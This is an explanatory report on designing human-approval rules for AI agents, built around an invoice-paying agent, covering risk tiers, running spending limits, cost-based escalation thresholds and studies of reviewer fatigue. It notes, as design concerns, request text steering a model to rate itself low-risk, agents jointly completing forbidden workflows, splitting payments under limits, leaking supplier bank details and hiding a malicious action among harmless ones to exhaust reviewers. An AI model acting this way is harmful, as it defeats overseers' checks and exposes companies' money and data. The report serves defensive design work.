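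Reading and sending need separate rules. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lets read-only actions proceed without approval as a baseline. This protects the records themselves, but an account number in the agent's context can end up in a later email, log or saved note. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, which by default can read files freely but must ask before making a network request. That rule protects the data only if the agent has no other way to send it out.

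The rule for sending data should list the fields an agent may send, because agents are poor at deciding what to leave out. IMDA describes a trial by Google and Singapore government bodies in which an agent filled in social assistance applications. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes considered these details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given.

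A company can also keep the data away from the agent. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, runs its payroll with an agent that never receives salaries, bank details or ID numbers. According to IMDA, the agent works with reference codes, and separate secure hardware does the calculations that need the real data. The invoice agent could likewise instruct the payment software to pay supplier 4471 without reading the account number. The agent would then have no account number to leak, though a wrong supplier number would still send the money to the wrong place.

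### Effects outside the company

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how many people or systems an action affects directly and how many depend on what it changes. An email to 900 suppliers is more serious than the same email to one. But editing an email template directly changes only one file and still alters every message that uses it, so the number of recipients isn't always a good guide to how far an action reaches.

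It also matters whether the recipient will rely on the message. If the agent tells a supplier that $12,000 will arrive on Friday, the supplier may ship more goods on credit, and a correction on Monday won't bring the goods back.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), sorts actions into twelve classes. It separates regulatory filings from ordinary outside messages because a filing is irreversible and has legal effect. This boundary can be hard to enforce in software, since an ordinary email can also have legal effect. For example, changing "Thanks, we have your quote" to "Thanks, we accept your quote" may create a contract. A simple solution is to let the agent send a few fixed messages without approval and require approval for anything it writes itself.

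### Reversibility

Reversibility affects all three criteria. The company can cancel an unsent payment, delete copied data while every copy is still inside the company, and sometimes withdraw an unread message.

Hsu and colleagues rank classes of action mainly by reversibility and consequence, from reading data up to moving funds, changing permissions and creating other agents. Data sensitivity is a separate label that can raise the risk of any class. The change of bank details in step 4 looks like an internal write, which they class as reversible and rank below an email to a customer. But the change is reversible only until a payment uses the new account, so the company should delay such payments. A 24-hour delay, for example, would give a clerk that long to restore the old account.

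Actions that the agent takes and then reports need a similar delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a brief window to cancel, such as 30 seconds. This could work for someone watching the screen, but an accounts clerk who checks notices twice a day would miss nearly every chance to cancel.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and repair are not enough when a harm is irreversible and larger than the company is willing to accept. The company has to prevent such a harm, either by withholding the permission or by sending the action through a separate system with its own authorisation. The need for prevention is hard to dispute, since discovering the harm afterwards won't undo it. It is harder to decide how much harm the company will accept.

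### Combining the criteria

Many companies will be tempted to combine the criteria into a single score. Suppose a company rates each action from 1 to 3 on money, data and outside effect, weights these 50%, 30% and 20%, and requires approval for scores of 2.0 or more.

| Action | Money | Data | Outside effect | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier $12,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | Waits |
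| Confirm a $45 payment and attach 2,000 suppliers' bank details | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | Goes through |

The small amount of money keeps the combined score low even though the data exposure is serious. Swapping the weights for money and data doesn't solve the problem, because the exposure then scores 2.2 but the $12,000 payment scores 1.8 and goes through without approval.

The company could lower the cutoff instead. With equal weights, an action that scores 3 on one criterion and 1 on the other two averages 1.67, the same as an action that scores 2, 2 and 1. A cutoff low enough to catch every serious exposure would therefore also hold many moderate actions for approval. Unequal weights make this worse, because the cutoff must then be low enough to catch a 3 on the criterion with the smallest weight.

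Another option is to use whichever criterion gives the strictest result. Liu and colleagues rate agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. An average would hide that 3, since an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages only 1.17. They also calculate the average to help separate the low and medium tiers, but under their rules it never changes the tier, because a single 2 makes the tier at least medium and an agent with no 2s or 3s always averages 1.

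The rule's drawback is that each new criterion sends more actions to the top tier. If 5% of actions score 3 on each criterion, and the scores are independent, three criteria put 14% of actions in the top tier and twelve put 46% there. Liu and colleagues also rate whole agents, and they give a 3 to any agent with full authority to carry out transactions. The invoice agent would be in the top tier, but the rating wouldn't show which of its six steps need approval.

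The company can also use separate gates, with a rule and an approver for each criterion. The $45 confirmation would pass the money gate, but the data gate would hold it for someone who knows what data may leave the company, whereas an accounts clerk might check the $45 and approve the email without opening the attachment. But some actions will have to wait for two people.

The order of the rules matters too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. If the company allows any action under $500, the $45 confirmation goes out before anyone considers the data. The rule should allow an action only if it is low-risk on money, data and outside effects.

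Separate gates are probably best for the invoice company. Low risk on one criterion can't offset a serious risk on another, and the reviewer knows what to look for. The strictest-criterion rule is simpler and would be good enough for a company where the same person approves everything.

Whichever method the company uses, the agent shouldn't sort its own actions. AWS recommends fixed rules, because text in a request could cause a language model to mark that request as low-risk. Experiments by Shang and colleagues suggest that models can also misjudge risk without an attack. They took 157 records of agent runs, changed one feature of the risk at a time, and cut each record off at a decision point. They then prompted 20 models to choose the next step and used a panel of language models to judge the answers.

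Unsafe actions were especially common after changes to the number of people affected or to the chance for review. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. This may partly follow from the definition of safety, since a risky request is less dangerous if a person will check it first. But a careful agent would be more cautious when nobody will check, and in about half of these cases the models evidently weren't cautious enough.

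### A tier table for the invoice agent

The limits in the table below are invented for illustration, and another company would need different ones. An action that fits more than one column goes in the rightmost of those columns.

| Step | Main concern | Agent acts alone | Acts and notifies | Waits for approval | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Data | Invoices in the accounts inbox | – | Files marked confidential | Other mailboxes |
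| 2. Match it to an order | Money | The amounts are equal | – | No order, or a different amount | The order is already paid in full |
| 3. Look up the supplier | Data | One record | 2 to 5 records | More than 5 records | Export of the whole supplier file |
| 4. Update the bank details | Money, in all later payments | – | – | Every change | Employees' accounts |
| 5. Pay | Money | Under $500 to a known account | $500 to $2,000 to a known account, with time to cancel | Over $2,000, a new account, or a running total over its limit | Countries where the company has no suppliers |
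| 6. Email a confirmation | Outside effect and data | Standard text to the address on file | – | Free text, an attachment or a new address | Other suppliers' bank details |

At step 2, the columns show whether the agent may continue, because matching an invoice changes nothing by itself. The run waits at steps 4 and 5 if the agent reads the $12,000 Marlow invoice correctly, but at step 2 if it misreads the name as "Harlow", because the Harlow order is for $12,400.

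The dollar limits in step 5 apply only if nothing looked wrong earlier in the run. If the supplier lookup timed out or the agent corrected itself, the payment is more likely to be wrong and should move at least one column to the right. A $300 payment would then need a notice, and a $1,500 payment would wait for approval.

### Why limits on single payments fail

Under this table, an agent can make 40 payments of $499 without any of them reaching the $500 limit. They total $19,960, nearly ten times the amount that would need approval as a single payment. The agent might do this without trying to evade the rule, by repeating a payment that the bank keeps failing to confirm or by paying 40 small invoices from the same forger.

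The danger is greater because one error can affect all 40 payments. If each payment has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is about $200, and the company is very unlikely to lose more than a few payments. If all 40 go to one account, and that account has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is still about $200, but the company has a 1% chance of losing the full $19,960.

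A running total limits this loss. AP2's budget rule allows a payment only if it and all earlier payments under the mandate add up to no more than the limit. With a budget of $1,000, two payments of $499 would go through and a third would fail.

A spending limit's effect depends on the period it covers. A daily limit of $2,000 allows four payments of $499, so all 40 would go through in ten days. Adding a monthly limit of $10,000 would stop them after 20. If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can spend nearly $4,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. Applying the limit to the previous 24 hours avoids this.

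The company also needs to limit total payments to each payee and to all payees together. A limit for each supplier doesn't cap the combined amount of 40 payments to 40 suppliers. Dakota's software applies both kinds of limit. When a customer adds a payee to an agent's mandate, Dakota also requires an overall limit, because each new payee would otherwise increase the total the agent could spend. For the same reason, a company with three agents that make payments needs a limit on their combined spending.

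Two runs can together exceed a spending limit if they check it at the same moment. Suppose the company has spent $1,600 of its $2,000 daily limit, and two runs each try to pay $399. Each check gives a total of $1,999 and allows the payment, so the company spends $2,398 that day. The payment software can prevent this by reserving the money when it checks the limit, then releasing it if the payment fails.

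Running totals also work for data and outside effects. An agent that looks up one record on each of 2,000 invoices has read the whole supplier file, and an agent that sends 900 separate emails has reached as many people as a mass mailing to 900. The limits in steps 3 and 6 should therefore include daily totals.

### Harmless steps that combine

Suppose a stranger emails the invoice agent and asks, "Which account do you have on file for Harlow?" The agent looks up the record, which it is allowed to do, and replies with Harlow's bank details. This breaks no rule if the company has one rule for reading records and another for sending emails, but none for doing one after the other.

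Dividing the work among several agents can make this harder to notice. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No single agent has permission for the whole action, but together they can carry it out. Hsu and colleagues recommend classifying and testing the whole system by what its agents can do together.

Rules about sequences of actions can address this. The payment and email software would label each run with what has already happened, then check the label before certain later steps.

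| What has happened in the run | What the agent wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| It read confidential data | Send a message to an outsider | Standard text only; anything else waits |
| It changed a supplier's account | Pay that supplier | Wait until someone has phoned the supplier |
| It created a new supplier | Make the first payment | Wait, whatever the amount |
| It read an email from an outsider | Change a permission | Refuse |

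The labels need to remain after the run ends. If the agent saves Harlow's account number in a note and a later run reads the note, that run needs the same label. The same applies when one agent passes its work to another. IMDA recommends a related method called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. A company could use the same map to trace how confidential data could get out.

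A rule about sequences of actions can easily be too strict. Every invoice run looks up a supplier at step 3 and emails a supplier at step 6, so a rule that held every message after a confidential read would hold every confirmation email. Standard messages avoid this problem because the email software fills in only the invoice number, amount and date.

Writing a rule for every pair of actions is also impractical, because an agent with 50 tools has 2,450 ordered pairs of different tools. Rules based on categories, such as "confidential data in, message out", are much easier to maintain. They still miss any combination that nobody anticipated, so the company also needs to withhold permissions the agent doesn't need.

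### What published schemes specify

Singapore's framework, the AWS guidance and AP2 cover different parts of the problem.

| Scheme | Money | Data | Outside effects | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Payments are a suggested point for approval | Access to sensitive data raises the risk; edits to it may need approval | Messages count as irreversible | Amounts and the definition of each tier |
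| AWS | Financial transactions need stricter approval | Reads go through; deletion needs stricter approval | Outside messages need stricter approval | Amounts, data classes and number of reviewers |
| AP2 | Limits on amount, budget, frequency, payee and date | No limits on data | Covers only the purchase | The value of every limit |

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The announcement from its digital ministry, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Version 1.5 followed in May. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and suggests that users could also set their own limits. The criteria are broad because the framework applies to many kinds of company.

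Its most detailed example of tiers comes from Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos rated each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos's agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

Dayos puts access requests in the automatic tier and permission changes in the forbidden one, though granting access usually means changing a permission. The company presumably distinguishes routine access from more serious changes, but the category names don't show where the boundary is.

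AWS has two sets of tiers that don't fully agree. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone, and medium-risk ones if they notify someone. A second AWS page requires a reviewer even for low-risk writes, so correcting a supplier's phone number would need a reviewer only under the second page. Both pages allow exceptions, and the second also allows standing approvals for narrowly defined routine actions.

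AP2 is much more exact about money, but its limits work only if software enforces them. FARIG, a small vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, records the budget and frequency limits but doesn't yet enforce them. A user could sign a mandate with a $1,000 budget and wrongly assume that a third $499 payment would fail.

The specification also seems inconsistent in two places. It defines the maximum for each payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that confused the two would set a limit 100 times too high or too low. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, to stop it from approving several purchases with the same mandate. This seems hard to reconcile with budgets and frequency limits, which exist so that an agent can use a mandate repeatedly.

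Most published sources give no dollar figures, and those that do rarely justify them. IMDA mentions approval for "a payment above a predefined amount" and leaves the amount to the company. AP2's figures only illustrate the format. Risk scores have the same problem. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's potential harm from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, then adds a measure of how dangerous its tools are. The maximum for that last measure was set for a simulation, and the paper says a real company would need to calibrate it against operational data.

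Terminal 3 comes closest to explaining a limit. Before each payroll run, it caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The invoice company could cap each payment at the purchase order amount plus a small margin for shipping. A cap like this stops an overpayment, but it doesn't determine how large a normal payment can be before a person has to review it. That threshold depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much a review costs.

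## At what level of risk is human approval worth its cost?

So far the invoice company has accepted an expected loss of $20 per payment. It can calculate a better figure from the cost of a review and the loss a review prevents.

Suppose a review costs c_l and an unreviewed error costs c_w. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while asking a clerk costs c_l every time. Asking is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, so the agent should escalate when

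p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a review costs $6 and an error costs $500, the agent should act without review only when it is at least 98.8% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 99.95% if the error costs $12,000.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold has the lowest expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of p is accurate. If the agent overestimates p by 2 percentage points, it will make the $500 payment without review even when its true chance of being right is only 96.8%. The expected loss is then $16, compared with $6 for a review.

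### Where the rule comes from

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. He assigned a weight to each type of error, rejection and correct reading, then looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Researchers now call the resulting threshold Chow's rule and usually cite his 1970 paper for it. If a rejection is c times as bad as an error, where c is a fraction, the machine should answer only when its estimated probability of being correct is above 1 − c.

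The machine can follow this rule without knowing an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine should answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure, because both are above 80%. Similarly, the invoice company should review a $12,000 payment whether its error rate is 2% or 5%, because any rate above 0.05% justifies review.

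*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the rule makes sense only if a rejection carries a greater loss than a correct answer and a smaller loss than an error. If a review carried a greater loss than the worst possible error, nobody should ever ask for one.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the more general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, with a separate cost for each kind of mistake. This matters for invoices because paying a forger and refusing a genuine supplier have different costs.

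### A limit in dollars

The basic rule assumes the clerk catches every error. Let q be the probability that a payment is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the cost of a review, and d the detection rate, the share of wrong payments the clerk stops.

Expected cost without review = q × L

Expected cost with review = c + q × (1 − d) × L

Review is cheaper when c is less than q × d × L, or

L > c/(q × d)

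If 2% of payments are wrong, the clerk catches 60% of the wrong ones and a review costs $6, review is worth its cost for payments above $6/(0.02 × 0.6) = $500. That limit would be $300 with a perfect clerk and $1,000 with one who caught only 30%. The limit is higher with a worse clerk because each review prevents less loss, even though the payments are no safer.

The formula also gives the largest expected loss (q × L) the company should accept on an unreviewed payment, which is c/d, or $10 here. The $20 in the earlier examples would be right if a review cost $12, or if the clerk caught only 30% of errors.

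### How earlier steps lower the limit

The 2% error rate might describe the payment step alone. But the invoice agent pays at its fifth step, and a mistake in any of the first four can make the payment wrong. If each step has a 2% chance of an error that spoils the payment, and the agent repairs none of them, then

q = 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

The limit falls from $500 to 6/(0.096 × 0.6), or about $104.

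| Step at which the agent pays | Chance the payment is wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | $500 |
| 2 | 4.0% | $253 |
| 3 | 5.9% | $170 |
| 5 | 9.6% | $104 |
| 10 | 18.3% | $55 |
| 20 | 33.2% | $30 |

If the company ignores the first four steps and keeps the $500 limit, an unreviewed $300 payment has an expected loss of about $29. Reviewing it would bring the expected total cost down to about $17.50, including the clerk's time. Over 1,000 such payments, the company loses about $11,300 by not reviewing them. A limit of $100 or $120 would do about as well as $104, though, because reviewing a $110 payment saves only 34 cents on average.

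If the errors aren't independent, the chance of at least one is between 2% and 10%, so the limit is between $100 and $500. The limit is higher if the agent fixes some of its mistakes before paying. In the earlier example of such an agent, 5.1% of payments were based on an error, which gives a limit of about $196.

The calculation also assumes that the clerk catches errors from every step equally well, but a wrong account already saved to the supplier's record is hard to spot at payment. If the clerk catches 60% of errors made at the payment step but only 10% of those made earlier, the limit rises to about $320.

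The higher limit is a bad sign, because the payments are wrong just as often and the clerk can do less about it. The company would gain more from a check at step 4 or from showing the clerk the original invoice. An upstream error lowers the limit only to the extent that the reviewer can catch it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also distinguishes a case's risk from the value of reviewing it, and argues that a company should rank cases for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can help, how much is at stake and what the review costs.

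Unreviewed actions can also make one another worse. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model this with a formula for the average cost per action, where a is the share of actions the agent takes without review:

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β sets how much that harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. If β is zero, the company should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't. If β is above zero, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed can lie between none and all, at (c − h)/(2βh).

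With β at 1.5 and h at 80% of the cost of a review, the agent should take only about 8% of actions alone. If the actions didn't affect one another, it should take all of them alone, because each review would cost more than the harm it prevented. Darapaneni and colleagues also give 78% as the best share of actions to take alone when h is "a third" of the review cost, but their formula gives 67% for a third and 78% for 0.3.

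Reportedly, nobody has estimated these parameters, so the model can't set a real limit. It does suggest that the company shouldn't judge each unreviewed action as if all the others were correct, and the Marlow case shows why.

### What the limit assumes

The $104 limit depends on several simplifications besides those about the steps.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| A wrong payment loses the full amount | If the company recovers 70% on average, the limit rises to about $350 |
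| The clerk never rejects a correct payment | If the clerk wrongly rejects 5% of them, at $40 each in delay and rework, the limit rises to about $135 |
| The error rate is the same for all amounts | Each range of amounts needs its own calculation |
| The cost of a review doesn't rise with the number of reviews | A busy clerk needs a higher limit |
| The company cares only about average losses | Rare, very large losses need stricter rules |

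The third assumption is especially weak when someone is trying to cheat. A forger who learns that payments under $104 go through without approval will send invoices for $103, and the error rate for small payments will rise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore lists exposure to adversaries as a separate criterion for how far to automate an action. The running totals described earlier limit the damage, but the company should also review a few small payments at random to detect changes in their error rate.

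The company also has to estimate q and d, and either estimate could be far off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (abstract, 2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The invoice company could set one limit for known accounts and another for new ones.

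### Do models escalate at the right point?

A company might tell an agent to ask for approval whenever it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families decide whether to ask. Their main results use four sets of recorded human decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

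Each model made a prediction and then chose to act on it or escalate. In most tests, the prompt gave the past accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, such as 91% for loan applicants with high credit scores. By varying this figure, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

These thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure over 100% means the line fitted to the results stayed above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points higher than that of the larger GPT-5-mini.

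Under the basic rule, a 53% threshold is right when an error costs about twice as much as a review, and a 91% threshold is right when it costs about 11 times as much. For a $12,000 payment and a $6 review, the ratio is 2,000, so even GPT-5-nano's threshold would be much too low, although the model might behave more cautiously if the prompt mentioned the money.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the stated accuracy figure and comparing the model's new escalation rate with its earlier ones. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one condition and 27 points too high in another. These estimates are inferred from the models' choices, so they would be wrong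 if a model responds to a stated accuracy differently than to its own confidence.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right confidence threshold for answering, and gave them more room to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

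| Model | No change | Told the costs | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Combining the two changes helped most, but Qwen still made the wrong choice about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight. The reasoning tests used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 in the other tests.

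Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of cases on every dataset, including the film data, which was not used in training.

This near-perfect result depends on giving the model the accuracy figure. Without it, the model's score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

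The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own reliability. The payment software can apply the rule without a language model by calculating c/(q × d). Finding q is harder, and the company needs a record of the agent's past payments to do it.

### Should some actions always need approval?

Many people think some actions need a person's approval regardless of the expected cost. They give three main reasons, and the case for always requiring approval differs for each.

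*Metis AI* (2026) argues that expected value is the wrong guide when an error is unbounded and unrecoverable, because it ignores the value of the options that the action permanently closes off. However, irreversibility alone is not a reason to abandon the cost rule. If a company can't recover a $45 payment sent to a fraudster, its loss is still only $45, and the rule can account for that. The argument is stronger when nobody can say how large the loss might be, because the rule needs a value for the loss, L.

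The case for always requiring approval is also stronger when nobody knows the error rate well enough. For a $1 million payment, a $6 review is worth its cost unless the error rate is below 1 in 100,000. Showing that the rate is that low would take roughly 300,000 payments without an error. Always reviewing such payments is therefore consistent with the cost rule, because a company could almost never justify skipping the review.

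Another reason is that the loss could be catastrophic. Suppose the company has $200,000 in the bank, and a certain kind of payment has a 1 in 50,000 chance of emptying the account. The expected loss is $4, and a clerk who catches 60% of errors would save $2.40, so by the rule a $6 review isn't worth it. But if the company makes 1,000 of these payments a year, it has a 2% chance each year of losing everything. Reviewing them all would cut that to 0.8% for $6,000. Many owners would pay, for the same reason they buy fire insurance.

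Some actions are too dangerous to allow even with a reviewer. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) gives examples such as using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing self-replicating code. It argues for structural limits that keep such power away from the system. A reviewer who misses 40% of errors would be poor protection against these harms.

The third reason is that the company owes the decision to someone else. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses to pay a self-employed cleaner who disputes a deduction. The company keeps the money, so its accounts may show a gain from the error. Adding the cleaner's loss to L wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the cleaner may have a right to a decision by a person even if the agent is more accurate.

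Darapaneni and colleagues treat such duties as limits on the cost calculation. Citing Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, they say that an agent must have no autonomy over decisions with legal effect on a person, "regardless of cost". This seems right for duties to other people, because a company can't excuse itself from a duty to the cleaner by showing that a clerk's time is expensive.

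### The cost of asking too often

The main objection to fixed gates is that every approval request uses up attention that a more dangerous action might need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends the owner's approval for all payments, deletions, permission changes and external messages, but also says that prompts stay meaningful only if they are reserved for consequential actions. These recommendations conflict for the invoice agent, because approving every payment and email would mean two requests per invoice, most of them trivial.

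In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated human review of a coding agent's actions. He labelled 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, deliberately including many hard cases. A program scored each action's risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught everything up to a certain number of reviews, then its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

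| Reviews before fatigue | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action for review was worse than sending about two-thirds. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who could handle 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

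Turan says these results follow from the fatigue he assumed, and no people took part. The simulation shows that more review can be less safe if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but it doesn't measure how quickly real clerks tire. Nor is it a reason to reject a short list of fixed gates. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 invoices involved a change of bank details, so a gate on those changes adds 500 reviews, while a gate on every payment adds 10,000 and costs $60,000.

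*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more work. When clerks are short of time, the true cost of a review is the loss they could have prevented by reviewing something else. Suppose 50 payments a day exceed the $104 limit, but the clerk has time to review only 20. The company should choose the 20 with the highest q × d × L. If reviewing the lowest-ranked of these saves $30 on average, the effective cost of a review is $30, and the limit rises to about $520. If that leaves too much risk, the company needs to add reviewers or reduce errors.

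### Combining fixed gates with the cost rule

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combines the two approaches in one rule. The agent escalates if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The structure is sensible, but the confidence threshold is the same for a $45 payment as for a $12,000 one, and if the list includes every irreversible action, the agent has to escalate every payment.

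The invoice company can fix both problems by keeping the list short and using expected cost for everything else. If G is the list of actions that always need approval, the agent should escalate when

the action is in G, or q × d × L > c

The payment software should check G first, so that a low estimated error rate can't override a fixed gate. Here is how the rule would work with a $6 review and a 60% detection rate:

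| Action | Chance it is wrong | Average saving from review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $80 | 9.6% | $4.61 | Agent acts |
| Pay $300 | 9.6% | $17.29 | Waits |
| Pay $300 after a separate check of the first four steps | 2% | $3.60 | Agent acts |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Any | Not needed | Always waits |
| Make a payment large enough to threaten the company | Any | Not needed | Always waits |
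| Refuse a self-employed worker's disputed claim | Any | Not needed | Always waits |

The two $300 payments have different results because an independent check removed most of the upstream risk from one of them. By the same rule, the $2,000 approval limit in the earlier tier table would suit a much more reliable agent, one whose payments are wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that approving each action isn't possible when a decision can't wait for a competent review. The company then has to either let the agent act within limits set in advance or not automate the action at all. For an invoice due at 5 p.m., it is usually better to wait for approval and pay late, since a late fee is smaller than a lost payment.

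Irreversible actions that aren't on the list still need a running total, as payments do. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for this. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (impossible to undo), and the agent must stop for a new authorisation when the total reaches a set limit. The invoice company would need to weight these scores by amount, because otherwise a $45 payment would use up as much of the budget as a $12,000 one.

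## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are asked to catch?

Many agent users stop approving actions one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stepping in also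 works better for programming than for payments, since a clerk can't interrupt a transfer that has already been sent.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but only single tool calls in agents that other companies had built on its models. It had Claude rate a random sample of 998,481 of those calls. Claude judged that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible and that 73% had a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

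All of this comes from one company's customers. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, and some of those sampled may have been tests rather than real work. Claude Code asks for approval by default, which explains part of the new users' caution. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The 0.8% figure would be far too low for the invoice agent, since two of its six steps are irreversible.

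Turning off approval sometimes leads to problems with files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. These counts can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely report sessions where nothing goes wrong.

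### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who keep approval prompts on approve 93% of them, and it warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure is not evidence of fatigue, though the fatigue may well be real. Four invented cases, each with 1,000 requests, show why.

| How often the agent is right | What the reviewer does | Requests approved | Wrong actions approved |
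|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | Catches every error | 930 | 0 |
| 93% | Refuses 7% at random without reading | 930 | 65 |
| 86% | Catches half of the errors | 930 | 70 |
| 93% | Approves everything without reading | 1,000 | 70 |

A perfect reviewer and a careless one can have the same approval rate. The 93% average shows that not every user approves every request without reading it, but some might. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, a company has to know which requests were wrong.

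### How many errors people catch

Experiments with known errors can show whether reviewers catch them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

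Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
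| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked to the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

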